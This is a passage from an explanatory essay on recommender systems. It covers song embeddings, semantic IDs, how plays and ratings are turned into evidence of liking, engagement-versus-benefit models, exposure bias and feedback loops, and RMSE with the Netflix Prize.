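For the yes-or-no table above, two numbers per song are almost enough. Suppose the computer arrives at (2, 1) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 2) for C. It could then predict the following, with an asterisk marking the songs each listener has actually played:

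| Listener | Vector | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0* | 1.0* | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0* | 1.0* | 0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.8* | 0.2 | 1.2* |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8* |

Listener 4 has played only C. Her predicted liking is (−0.1 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, so the service should offer her A. A scores higher because listener 3 played both C and A. The model has no information about how the songs sound. The computer chose the two columns of numbers only because they made the errors small, though someone might call one column "acoustic" and the other "danceable".

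Two models that make identical predictions can give different results when their vectors are used to find similar songs, for instance to fill a "more like this" page. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show how this can happen. Dividing the first number in every song's vector by four, and multiplying the first number in every listener's vector by four, leaves every prediction in the table unchanged. But A is now (0.5, 1), B is (0.5, 0) and C is still (0, 2). Before the change, A was closer to B than to C, with cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.45. Afterwards the two values are swapped, and A is closer to C.

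The choice of penalty determines whether the similarities are arbitrary. The usual penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, which fixes their scale. Another applies to the product of the two small tables and leaves the scale open, but earlier experiments found that this penalty predicts new data better. An engineer who chooses it for accuracy may therefore get arbitrary similarities. Steck and colleagues, who work at Netflix, proved this only for simple linear models, though they expect deep neural networks to have the same problem or a worse one. They add that even the usual penalty may not give the similarities that best match meaning.

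### Describing the song itself

A song that came out this morning has no listeners, so its row in the table is all zeros and collaborative filtering can't compare it with other songs. Brian Whitman of The Echo Nest criticised the technique for neglecting new and obscure music. Engineers who want to recommend such songs have to get their numbers from something other than listening data.

One option is to compute the numbers from a song's recording. Software can measure tempo, loudness and timbre, or a neural network can convert the sound into a long vector. This works for any song with an audio file, but Seaver notes that audio analysis often produced strange and unsatisfactory results when companies used it alone. A small recent experiment suggests one reason. In *On Dimensions of Taste (Report)*, the developer islamtayeb tried two ready-made audio models and found that both scattered similar-sounding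 tracks across four or more clusters. One was trained to predict the genre tags on Discogs, an online record database, so its vectors separated tags well but didn't necessarily group songs that sounded alike to this listener. One developer's test is thin evidence about audio models in general, but the distances between any learned vectors reflect the task used for training.

People can also score songs by hand. In Pandora's Music Genome Project, musically trained staff scored each song on several hundred questions, in effect writing a vector with one entry for each answer. These entries have names, so an analyst can see why two songs are close. But the company has to decide in advance which qualities matter. If no question distinguishes two songs, they have the same vector, even if a listener loves one and hates the other.

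The Echo Nest's software also collected web pages about artists, such as reviews and blog posts, and extracted the words and phrases that writers used for each one. An artist's vector could then hold a weight for each term, such as "dreamy" or "Icelandic". Text can capture an artist's scene and reputation, which recordings don't contain, but it favours artists whom people write about and depends on writers' vocabulary. Chodos (2019), in *What does Music mean*, argues that any recommendation, by a human or a machine, depends on ideas about which features of music are salient and what makes music similar. In these systems, those ideas are built into the questions, the training tasks and the choice of web pages.

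### Turning items into codes

In 2025 and 2026, several large services described systems that also give each item a short code, called a semantic ID. A language model can produce the code one part at a time, much as it produces words. Mei and colleagues gave each song a four-part code with 64 options for each part, which allows more than 16 million codes. The codes are learned, so songs by the same artist or in a similar genre may share their first parts, and what the model learns about one song then helps it with the others. Random codes would identify songs just as well but wouldn't group similar songs this way.

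Spotify uses such codes for podcasts. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with a vector computed from an episode's title and description. The system finds the nearest of 256 reference points, records that point's number, and subtracts the point from the vector. If the vector were (9, 4) and the nearest point (8, 5), the remainder would be (1, −1). The system then repeats the process on the remainder with another 256 points, for four rounds in total. An episode's code might be 13, 65, 188, 7. The earlier numbers tend to represent broad topics, such as news, and the later ones narrower topics, such as sports news.

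To recommend something, the model estimates how likely each part of a code is to come next, given the listener's history. *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation* (2026) notes that researchers often define a user's preference for an item as the product of these probabilities:

preference = P(part 1) × P(part 2, given part 1) × P(part 3, given parts 1 and 2) × …

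If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is their product, 0.06. Items with the same first part also share the first probability. If the model sets that probability at 1%, none of those items can score above 1%, however well one might suit the listener. The way items were grouped by similarity, before the model had any data about this listener, therefore limits what it can recommend to her.

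Spotify and YouTube made different choices about whether to use behaviour data in their codes. Spotify's team deliberately left listening data out of its podcast codes, because new episodes need codes before anyone has heard them and codes based on listening would keep shifting as behaviour changed. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system now running on YouTube. Its codes combine several descriptions of a video's content, and training also pulls together videos that people often watch together, because content alone may miss what users perceive as similar. Both companies hold content descriptions and behaviour logs, so neither choice was due to a lack of data.

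Yandex's song codes show how an existing recommender can influence which songs a new one treats as similar. *Sona Technical Report* describes feeding the first 90 seconds of each track, along with its title, artists and tags, into a language model that accepts audio. Engineers then adjust the resulting vectors to bring pairs of related songs close together. About 20 million pairs are songs by the same artist that people tend to play together. Another 220 to 240 million are songs by different artists that the company's existing recommender had served in the same response. More than nine in ten pairs therefore come from that recommender's output, which can include songs the listener skipped.

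In an A/B test, adding the new podcast recommender to Spotify's home page raised listening to shows outside people's regular habits by 5.4% per user. In another, Yandex replaced more than 15 candidate generators and its ranking models on smart speakers with a single model, and total listening time rose by 6.3%. But these tests compared whole systems, and Spotify's model, for example, also received a vector for each listener from collaborative filtering. The gains show that the codes were useful, but not that they group items as listeners would.

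For *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), Netflix engineers wrote out people's viewing histories and information about titles as text for a language model. They described long plays and thumbs-up in detail, left out very short plays, and compressed binge-watching instead of listing each episode. This selection cut the text to about a third of its original length with almost no loss of ranking quality in offline tests. As with play counts, engineers have to decide how to record what people watch, such as whether ten episodes in a weekend take up ten lines or one.

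Different teams in a company can also use the same representations. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a shared store of vectors for titles, games and member profiles. Once engineers register a new set of vectors there, any team can adopt it by changing a setting. This saves a great deal of work, and it means many products can use one team's idea of similarity even though their own engineers never discussed it.

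### Checking similarity by ear

There is no objective measure of whether two songs are alike, so the people who build recommender systems judge by listening, as Brad did with his radio stations at Whisper. The company's quality assurance team, mostly interns, also ran artists through new algorithms and judged whether the results made sense. The most puzzling cases went to their manager, "Ellie". One of her colleagues said the work required "a Wikipedia kind of knowledge" about music, meaning broad but sometimes shallow.

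Seaver himself scored audio clips at conferences through a more formal process. He told Jerzak that he would hear a clip of perhaps ten seconds, then rate about 50 results from competing algorithms. He wasn't always sure which rock bands counted as classic rock, and he was even worse at recognizing regional styles of rap.

Gaps like this can hide differences between algorithms. Suppose that, given a Houston rap track, one algorithm recommends ten more from Houston and another recommends rap from all over the country. A knowledgeable fan might give them 9 and 4 out of 10. A scorer who can't tell regional styles apart might give both a 7, so the algorithms would tie and the developer who had worked on regional style would get no credit. Adding more scorers would help only if some of them knew rap better. The same panel could reward much finer distinctions in rock.

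Building a recommender also changes how engineers hear music. In his summary of Seaver's book, Pleasants describes designers who tune a genre detector until its output matches their expectations, and who also strain to hear whatever it has detected. This makes it hard to treat their agreement with the system as independent evidence that it works.

Spotify's podcast team has partly automated this kind of check. Employees rate lists of recommended episodes for topic, host, style and freshness, and a language model does a similar job on a larger scale, using a summary of the listener's interests and part of each episode's transcript. D'Amico and colleagues report that in one round, the employees and the language model preferred one version of the recommender, while another scored higher on the standard accuracy measure. That second version had scored well by recommending popular episodes. The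 team uses the employees' ratings to calibrate the language model, so if employees can't tell two styles apart, the model may not learn to either.

### Does the "magic" need an informed viewer?

Early collaborative filters had no data about sound, yet they often grouped songs that sounded alike, because people tend to play similar-sounding songs. Developers called this the magic of collaborative filtering. Seaver gave Jerzak the example of a film recommender that placed films of the same genre side by side without any information about genre. He argued that much of the magic was in the viewer's mind, because only someone who already knows the films can see that the neighbouring ones belong together.

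Researchers rely on people's knowledge of the titles to judge whether a model's similarities make sense. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a model to the viewing of about two million Netflix users in the United States and, as a check, reports that the model produces "reasonable" similarities between titles. A reader who doesn't know the shows can't assess that claim. Steck and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They knew of no good measure of semantic similarity, so they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and tested whether cosine similarity could recover the groups.

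That experiment also shows a limit to Seaver's claim. The correct groups were known in advance, so a person with no knowledge of any culture could have marked the answers. Real data allow a similar test. An engineer can hide some of each listener's plays, have the model predict them, and count the correct predictions without recognising a single song. The pattern is there whether or not anyone can interpret it, but it takes an informed viewer to see that a group of dots is film noir.

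But culture also affects the prediction test, because it shaped what users listened to. Bluegrass fans play bluegrass records partly because they know what bluegrass is and where to find more of it. The program doesn't need this knowledge because its users' listening already reflects it.

Seaver also made the stronger suggestion that people who know a subject fill in gaps in a system's output and cover over its mistakes, and he extended this to ChatGPT. Researchers could test this by showing film fans a real map and one with the titles shuffled. If the fans found the shuffled map nearly as convincing, most of what made the real map convincing would come from the fans themselves. If they rejected the shuffled map, they would be recognising something in the real one that the model had recovered from the data.

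### Genres as clusters of listening

When a cluster is large and stable enough, a company may name it as a genre. Spotify's genres included "float house" and "deep cello", as well as "focus", which describes a situation more than a style. Seaver explains that these are names for patterns of listening. An artist today may find out only afterwards that she has made a float house album, whereas musicians once set out to make bluegrass records.

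The best-known catalogue of such genres is Every Noise at Once, a map that the data analyst Glenn McDonald began at The Echo Nest and continued at Spotify. *On Wandering the Paths of a Spotify Analyst's Mad Music Map*, in PopMatters, reports over 1,500 genres on it, including "solipsynthm", "catstep" and "deep discofox". By April 2023 the map had 6,129, according to the Répertoire des écritures numériques entry *Every Noise at Once*, which calls them "genre-shaped distinctions", a term that leaves open whether they are genres.

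A recommender can refer to a cluster as "cluster five" and needs a descriptive name only when a listener or an advertiser has to see it. Seaver points out that Spotify's Daily Mix playlists usually list a few artists instead of a genre. A listener who sees "artists like" a singer she enjoys will work out what they have in common, but an unfamiliar genre name might make her think the music isn't for her. A name can also change the music, because an artist who learns that her work is float house might start making more of it. The name would then partly shape the cluster.

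The older genres weren't natural categories either. Seaver warns against treating the American record industry of around 1960 as the way music is normally organised. Record companies and radio stations also grouped music for their own purposes. But a listener who thinks a shop has put a record in the wrong section can at least see the section, while she may never learn which cluster her recommendations come from.

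### A space that builders both find and make

Developers call these vectors and clusters together a "music space", in which similar songs are near each other. They generally think they partly found this space and partly made it, and *Parks and Recommendation* (Seaver, 2015) describes how they express this in metaphors of parks and gardens. Tim Quirk, then head of Google Music, said in 2012 that people like him were "park rangers" who maintained the paths and let visitors choose where to go. He added that visitors might not feel "our hand on their backs", but that it was there.

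Critics often think companies use such metaphors to disown their choices by making them seem natural. Seaver reads the metaphors more generously, since a garden is neither wild nor wholly under the gardener's control, and he found that engineers experienced the music space as unruly. Still, the people who choose how to count plays come close to deciding which songs are near each other, while a park ranger doesn't usually decide which hills are next to each other.

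In *Noise Adjustments* (2013), McDonald acknowledged that his genre map wasn't strictly a data visualisation and described how he had flipped its axes. He first put electric music on the left and acoustic music on the right, then moved electric to the top and acoustic to the bottom. For *The Sounds of Places*, which arranges countries by the sound of their most distinctive music, he rotated the layout 90 degrees because it then matched real geography a little, a resemblance he found "bizarre and intriguing".

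These choices are arbitrary but fairly harmless. Turning a map changes how it looks but not the distances on it, so each genre keeps its neighbours. Stretching one axis, as in the example from Steck and colleagues, can give a song new neighbours, and so can counting plays instead of listeners or training on pairs that an old recommender served together. Builders influence the music space most through choices that can change a song's neighbours, and a listener can't see those choices in the finished map.

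## Choosing what counts as evidence of liking

Comparing songs by who has played them makes sense only if people mostly play songs they like. Often they do, but they also play songs by accident, out of curiosity, or because nobody changed the station. Engineers therefore have to decide which actions and statements count as evidence of liking, and how much each one counts.

They call deliberate judgements, such as stars and thumbs, explicit feedback, and evidence from behaviour, such as plays and skips, implicit feedback.

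### Comparing statements with behaviour

Explicit feedback takes effort, so services get little of it. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset covering 11 months of activity by a million Yandex Music users. The dataset contains 4.65 billion listens but only 89 million likes and 12 million dislikes, or about 52 listens for every like and 400 for every dislike.

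A service can get more ratings by making them easier to give. Hanna (2017), in *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems*, notes that Netflix had just replaced its five-star ratings with a less demanding thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumb carries less information than a star rating, since a thumbs-up looks the same whether someone adored a film or found it pleasant.

Users aren't always honest in their explicit feedback. Hanna points out that other people can often see a user's ratings, so someone may avoid pressing "love" on a song she doesn't want to admit she likes. Behaviour is less influenced by how users want to appear, although people who know that a system tracks them may change what they click on to steer its recommendations.

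The main weakness of implicit feedback is that its meaning is unclear, especially when a user does nothing. A thumbs-down plainly expresses dislike. But as Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) explain in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, a person who didn't watch a television show may dislike it, never have heard of it, or have been out that evening. Even watching is ambiguous, because the television could be on while the viewer is asleep.

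Explicit feedback can be ambiguous too. During those 11 months, Yandex's users withdrew 33 million likes, more than a third as many as they gave. Some had presumably stopped liking the song. Others may have pressed the button by mistake or been tidying a list of saved songs.

### Why averaging stars is contested

Statisticians call star ratings ordinal because they have an order but no fixed distances between them. A four-star rating is higher than a two-star rating, but it doesn't mean that the person liked the film twice as much. The step from two stars to three may not be as large as the step from four to five. Anyone who averages the ratings assumes that the steps are equal.

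Suppose three people give Film A four stars each, while Film B gets five, five and two. Both films average four. The table shows what happens if the steps between stars have different sizes:

| Values for one to five stars | Film A's average | Film B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 (loving a film is far better than liking it) | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 (a poor film is far worse than an average one) | 4.00 | 3.67 |

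All three sets of values keep the stars in the same order, so the ratings can't show which set is right. The choice matters here because opinions of Film B are divided. If its ratings had been three, three and two, Film A would have ranked higher under all three sets.

In a 2011 blog post, the recommender researcher Xavier Amatriain complained that researchers treat star ratings as if the steps between them were equal. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that researchers never dealt with this problem properly. Common measures of correlation and prediction error make this assumption, and so do the linear models that researchers train on ratings. Most of the field has since moved from predicting ratings to producing ranked lists, often from clicks. But Said and colleagues argue that popular ranking methods make a similar assumption, that a small set of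 clicks reveals a person's true order of preference.

Engineers who use averages can reply that averages are simple, and that unequal steps between stars will often change few rankings. They could instead use the median, which depends only on the order of the ratings, or a model that estimates where each user draws the line between one star and the next. But Film B's median would be five stars, which doesn't reflect the two stars one person gave it.

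### People disagree with their own ratings

Some people change their answers, and even a perfect model of the rating scale would have to account for this. In 2009, Amatriain and two colleagues had 118 people rate the same 100 films in three sessions on different days. They also examined whether film order and the timing of the ratings affected consistency.

The researchers compared each person's ratings between sessions using RMSE, which measures the typical size of a gap. The RMSE ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 stars across comparisons. For example, if someone rates ten films twice and changes four of her ratings by one star, the RMSE is √(4/10), or about 0.63 stars.

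This inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can be. If she gives a film three stars on Monday and four on Friday, no single prediction can match both. The best compromise, 3.5, misses each by half a star. Researchers call this limit the "magic barrier". A model that seems to beat it may be fitting noise in the data.

The barrier is lower than the gap between sessions because that gap includes the inconsistency of both ratings. If the two ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, dividing the gap by √2 gives the error that would remain even if a system knew each person's average opinion exactly, which is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars for the 2009 results. Asking people to rate each film twice and averaging the answers would reduce the noise but double the work for users who already rate very little.

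### How a log becomes a label

Services with few ratings have to learn mainly from behaviour, which is just as noisy. Hanna analysed about 180 million plays by some 470,000 people on a music streaming platform in September 2016. About 24% of the plays ended within five seconds and 34% within 30 seconds. Some listeners were skipping songs they disliked, while others were clicking through a playlist to find a particular track.

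Recommender builders sometimes count only plays of at least 30 seconds. In Hanna's data, that rule would discard about 61 million plays, including most of the evidence about what people rejected.

Hu and colleagues took a different approach for a television recommender. They had viewing logs from about 300,000 set-top boxes and no ratings at all. Their method separates whether a person likes something from how confident the system can be about it:

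preference p = 1 if the person has played the item at all, and 0 if not

confidence c = 1 + αr

Here r is the number of plays, with a partial play counting as a fraction, and α is a constant the engineers choose. They found that 40 worked well. With α at 40, an item has a confidence of 1 if the person has never played it, 41 after one play and 401 after ten.

The computer looks for user and item vectors that minimise the following, along with the usual penalty on large numbers:

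the sum, over every user and item, of c × (p − predicted preference)²

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for three songs: one the listener has never played, one played once, and one played ten times. The squared error is 0.25 for each, but after weighting, the songs add 0.25, 10.25 and 100.25 to the total. Correcting the prediction for the song with ten plays would therefore reduce the total most.

The target is 1 for any song a listener has played, whether once or ten times. Hu and colleagues reason that a higher count doesn't necessarily mean greater liking, since someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she quite likes every week. Repeated viewing does make it less likely that she watched by accident.

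The model also learns from items a person has never played, treating them as weak evidence that the person doesn't like them. If it used only played items, every target would be 1, and it could fit them all by predicting that everyone likes everything.

The formula for confidence is itself a choice. Some programmes in the television data had accumulated hundreds of viewings because a video recorder was taping them for hours a day. Hu and colleagues therefore used a logarithm instead:

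c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), with ε = 0.00000001

If α is still 40, one viewing now gives a confidence of about 738 and ten give about 830, only 12% more. Under the simpler formula, ten viewings count almost ten times as much as one.

They also adjusted for televisions that people had left on. Viewers probably want the show they tune in to, but the ones that follow may be playing to an empty room. The third show after a change of channel counted half as much, and the fifth counted for almost nothing.

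To compare ways of reading the log, they trained models on four weeks of viewing and predicted what people would watch in the following week. For each person they ranked every show, then checked how far down the list the shows she actually watched appeared. Lower percentages are better, and the last three models in the table all used vectors of 100 numbers:

| How the system ranked shows | Average position of shows people watched |
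|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Most popular first | 16.46% |
| Amount of viewing treated as strength of liking | 13.40% |
| Watched or not, with equal confidence | 10.49% |
| Watched or not, weighted by confidence | 8.56% |

Treating viewing time as a direct measure of liking predicted less well than the other interpretations, which is good evidence against it, at least for this service. But the test also depended on the engineers' decisions. They removed shows from the test that a person had already watched in the training period, because predicting those was too easy, and they ignored viewings of less than half a show because these were weak evidence of liking. So watching 20% of a show counted as liking it in the training data but not in the test data.

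### One listener under three rules

Suppose a listener starts a 240-second song and stops after 35 seconds, then plays it in full the next day. One plausible rule counts any play of at least 30 seconds as a like. Another requires half the song, the threshold Ploshkin and colleagues used for positive listens when they compared recommenders on the Yandex data. The simpler formula from Hu and colleagues adds up the fraction of the song heard in every play, so r is 35/240, or about 0.15, after the first day and 1.15 after the second.

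| Rule | Label after the first day | Labels after the second day |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 seconds | Like | Two likes |
| At least half the song | Not a like | One not a like, one like |
| Any play, weighted by confidence | Like, with confidence 6.8 | Like, with confidence 46.8 |

The right rule depends on why she stopped the song and who chose it the next day, and the log records neither. If she stopped the first time because her train had arrived, the half-song rule records a failure that had nothing to do with the song. If the opening bored her and her flatmate chose the song the next day, the 30-second rule records two likes when she felt none. Under the confidence method, the abandoned play slightly raises the confidence that she likes the song, from the 41 that a full play alone would give.

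Thresholds also suit some kinds of music better than others. A 30-second threshold covers most of a 45-second punk song but only the opening of a 20-minute raga. The half-song rule treats the two more evenly, but the raga then counts as played only after ten minutes.

Hanna proposes using more of the log, treating very short plays as possible dislikes and replays as signs of liking. The usual evaluation counts any play as a success, so it can reward a system for recommending songs that people reject. In Hanna's tests, many of the recommendations it counted as successes had ended in skips. Filtering the training data by play duration and replays improved the recommendations, although earlier research had found that simple yes-or-no data gave the most accurate predictions of what people would play.

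### Do acts reveal more than statements?

These rules share the assumption that behaviour is a good guide to what people want. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) calls this approach behaviourism and describes it as dominant in the field. Its followers prefer implicit feedback to ratings, judge systems by what users do in A/B tests, and tend to ignore what users say when it conflicts with what they do.

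The term comes from psychology, where B. F. Skinner studied how rewards shape habits. In his experiments, pigeons pressed a lever incessantly when it released food only some of the time, and software designers later used this work as a model. Seaver traces how popular business books and a laboratory at Stanford spread such ideas through Silicon Valley in the years before and during his fieldwork. Behaviourism was closer to professional common sense for people like Mike, who talked of getting new listeners "hooked". Most of the engineers Seaver met hadn't taken it up as a formal theory.

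Behaviour is practical to rely on because it is plentiful and predicts further behaviour very well. Amatriain, drawing on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, wrote that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". Ekstrand and Willemsen quote this remark and largely accept it for films and shopping. People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Someone may tell a film service that she loves subtitled documentaries but watch comedies every night, and she may be happy with the comedies.

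A viewer who watches more comedies than her stated taste suggests may have misjudged her taste, or she may wish she watched fewer. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that either can explain a conflict between words and actions. A system that follows her behaviour will serve her well in the first case but make her behaviour harder to change in the second. The viewing log is identical in both cases, so builders who want to tell them apart have to ask her.

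They take an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was whether people watched, which couldn't show whether someone was getting value from the service or was addicted to it. Their case for explicit feedback is strongest for goals that past behaviour can't reveal, such as eating healthier food or developing a new taste in music.

A team that included Ekstrand later found it hard to combine the two kinds of evidence. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built POPROX, a research platform that emails people personalised news. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. As far as the team knew, no public dataset contained stated interests of this kind, so they couldn't train a model on them.

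Higley and colleagues ended up ranking articles once by clicks and once by stated topics, then merging the two lists. But they found no guidance in the research literature on how much each list should count. If a subscriber asks for no sport and then clicks on three football stories, the system has to prioritize either her request or her clicks. They settled such questions largely by "taste-testing" the recommendations, as Brad did with his radio stations, but they weren't satisfied with this method.

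### When people use a service more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically how users' behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

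Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a considered self thinks about how the whole session will turn out. After each video, the impulsive self continues to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave. It stays interested after each video with probability q, and once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it.

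Let v be the average value of a video while the considered self is interested, and W the value of spending the same time on something else. For someone who uses the service, the averages are:

videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that she wants. The second covers the extra videos she watches on impulse, when she would rather be doing something else. If the net benefit would be negative, she decides on reflection not to open the app.

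Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1, so that she wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens if the company chooses videos that are harder to stop watching but no more valuable:

| Chance of carrying on by impulse (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

A company that measures only session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation, the choice that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit.

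Longer sessions can also mean that she benefits more. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q to 0.9, she watches ten on average and gets a net benefit of 10. The company would see sessions of ten videos in both cases, even though the other service is worth nothing to her. In cases in between, where more compulsive videos are also more enjoyable, her benefit rises with session length up to a point and then falls.

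This result is theoretical and doesn't show how much real use is impulsive. The model also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count, a moral judgement that some people would dispute. A person may spend an evening on silly videos and be right to think it was well spent, even if she had planned to do something else. But the argument holds even if most use isn't impulsive, as long as there is enough impulsive use for a company to mistake it for enjoyment, and the company can't rule that out from session length alone.

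### Logs cover only what a service has shown

Behaviour has another weakness as evidence, because people can react only to what they come across. In the Yandex Music dataset, 49% of listens came from recommendations. A song the recommender never offers will get few plays, and an engineer who reads the log may conclude that people don't want it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) calls this exposure bias, which occurs when past recommendations affect users' behaviour and therefore the data a system records.

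Exposure bias has at least two sources. A service may show some items more often than others, and it may show some alongside stronger competition. If a good song always appears next to a huge hit, it will get fewer clicks than an equally good song that appears among weak alternatives. One remedy is to train the model on the whole set of options a user saw, so that losing to a hit counts less against a song than losing to something unpopular.

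Engineers can also correct for uneven exposure by giving more weight to reactions to rarely shown items. If the old system showed a song to one suitable listener in 100, each reaction to it can be counted as 100. But this doesn't work for a song the system never showed, because there are no reactions to weight. Said and colleagues regard such items as the core problem with testing recommenders on old data.

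A feedback loop develops when the system learns from data that its own recommendations produced. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how this loop makes popular items increasingly dominant while others remain obscure. Users the system serves badly also tend to generate less data, so it keeps serving them badly.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a single change can disturb such a loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and raised the ranking scores of these videos in their feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each person once a reminder appeared in their feed.

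The researchers compared 100,000 users in the boosted group with 100,000 in the group without the boost. About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues explain this by saying that, before the campaign, the recommender had underestimated how much some users would like celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got too little evidence to correct the mistake. The reminders produced new evidence of their tastes, and the system then recommended more celebrity entertainment.

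The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers used changes in people's feeds and behaviour to infer what the recommender had learned. Even if the explanation is right, the recommender learned that these people would watch celebrity videos in the middle of the night. The platform had presented the campaign as a way to help them stop, but in the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, the platform may have found a better way to appeal to their impulsive selves.

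### Exploring on purpose

Builders can break the loop by showing people some items that the system wouldn't otherwise choose. A typical user of the Chinese platform gets about 400 videos a day. If the platform reserved just four of those, or 1%, for a kind of video it rarely shows her, it would collect 120 reactions in a month. Suppose the system had predicted that she would watch 12 of these videos, or 10%, and she watched 72. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

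Choosing these items at random wastes some places on items the system already has plenty of data on. A more efficient method adds a bonus to each item's score that shrinks as evidence accumulates, for instance 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the system has shown the item. Suppose a familiar artist has a predicted score of 0.6 after 100 showings, and a new artist has 0.5 after four. The bonus raises the familiar artist's score to 0.7 and the new artist's to 1.0, so the system shows the new artist first. If her predicted score is still 0.5 after 100 showings, her total falls to 0.6, and the system now has evidence for ranking the familiar artist above her.

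Some of the extra items a system recommends to explore a user's taste will be bad. Builders can show lean-back listeners few of these items, but then the system learns little about their taste.

Getting each person to explore more doesn't guarantee variety overall. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) discusses evidence that recommenders can widen what individuals try while concentrating demand across the whole population. If a service introduces a million listeners to the same new artist, each listener's range grows, but the total audience becomes more concentrated.

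Training a system once and testing it on old data can't reveal such effects, because they depend on what happens after the system retrains on its own results. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the research, reports that most proposed remedies for bias have been tested only in this way. A remedy could make one week's recommendations more varied but lose its effect over the following months, as people respond to the new songs and the system learns from their responses.

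## Choosing the measure of success

Almost any change to a recommender, such as ranking unfamiliar artists higher, will please some users and annoy others, so a team's measure of success largely determines which changes it keeps. In the field's first fifteen years, researchers mostly judged a recommender by how closely it predicted people's ratings. Companies now usually judge it by how much people use the service and whether they come back. Netflix used both measures within a few years, and its staff published a good deal about why.

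### How RMSE scores a recommender

RMSE, the measure of how far people's ratings drifted between sessions, can also compare a system's predictions with the ratings people actually gave:

RMSE = √(the sum of (predicted − actual)² / the number of ratings)

Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more. One prediction that is two stars off adds as much to the sum as four predictions that are one star off.

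Here are two systems' predictions for one viewer and three films:

| | Her rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Film 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Film 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMSE | | 0.93 | 0.45 |

For System A, the squared errors are 2.25, 0.36 and 0, which average 0.87, and the square root is 0.93. System B has less than half that error, but it ranks her second favourite film first. If the service has room for one recommendation, only System A will give her the film she loves.

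System B could still be the better choice if users see the predicted ratings, because the numbers themselves then need to be accurate. Netflix used to display a predicted star rating beside each film, and a viewer who saw 3.5 stars might skip a film she would have given five. If the system just uses the predictions to sort a list, only their order matters.

RMSE also gives full weight to errors on films that nobody would recommend. If a user hates a film, predicting one star instead of two lowers the error but doesn't change the top of her list. Jannach and Bauer (2020) point out in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that even a perfect prediction may be worth little to a shop, because the customer might have bought the item anyway.

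A system with much lower error will often rank films better too, so the three-film example shows a possible failure rather than a typical one. RMSE was also convenient, because anyone with a file of old ratings could calculate it, and laboratories could compare results without having users of their own.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could cut the error of its own recommender, Cinematch, by 10%. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 customers on 17,770 films, covering only 1.2% of the possible customer-film pairs.

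Contestants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that the company withheld. The published rules (Netflix, 2006) split these randomly into two halves, without revealing which ratings were in which. A public leaderboard showed each team's RMSE on the "quiz" half, but the "test" half decided the prize. If the quiz half had decided it, a team could have submitted many slightly different sets of predictions and used the scores to fit the hidden ratings.

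Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test half, so the target was 0.8572. The difference was less than a tenth of a star, but it was nearly as large as Cinematch's own improvement over predicting each film's average rating. On the quiz half, predicting the averages gave an RMSE of 1.054, compared with Cinematch's 0.9514.

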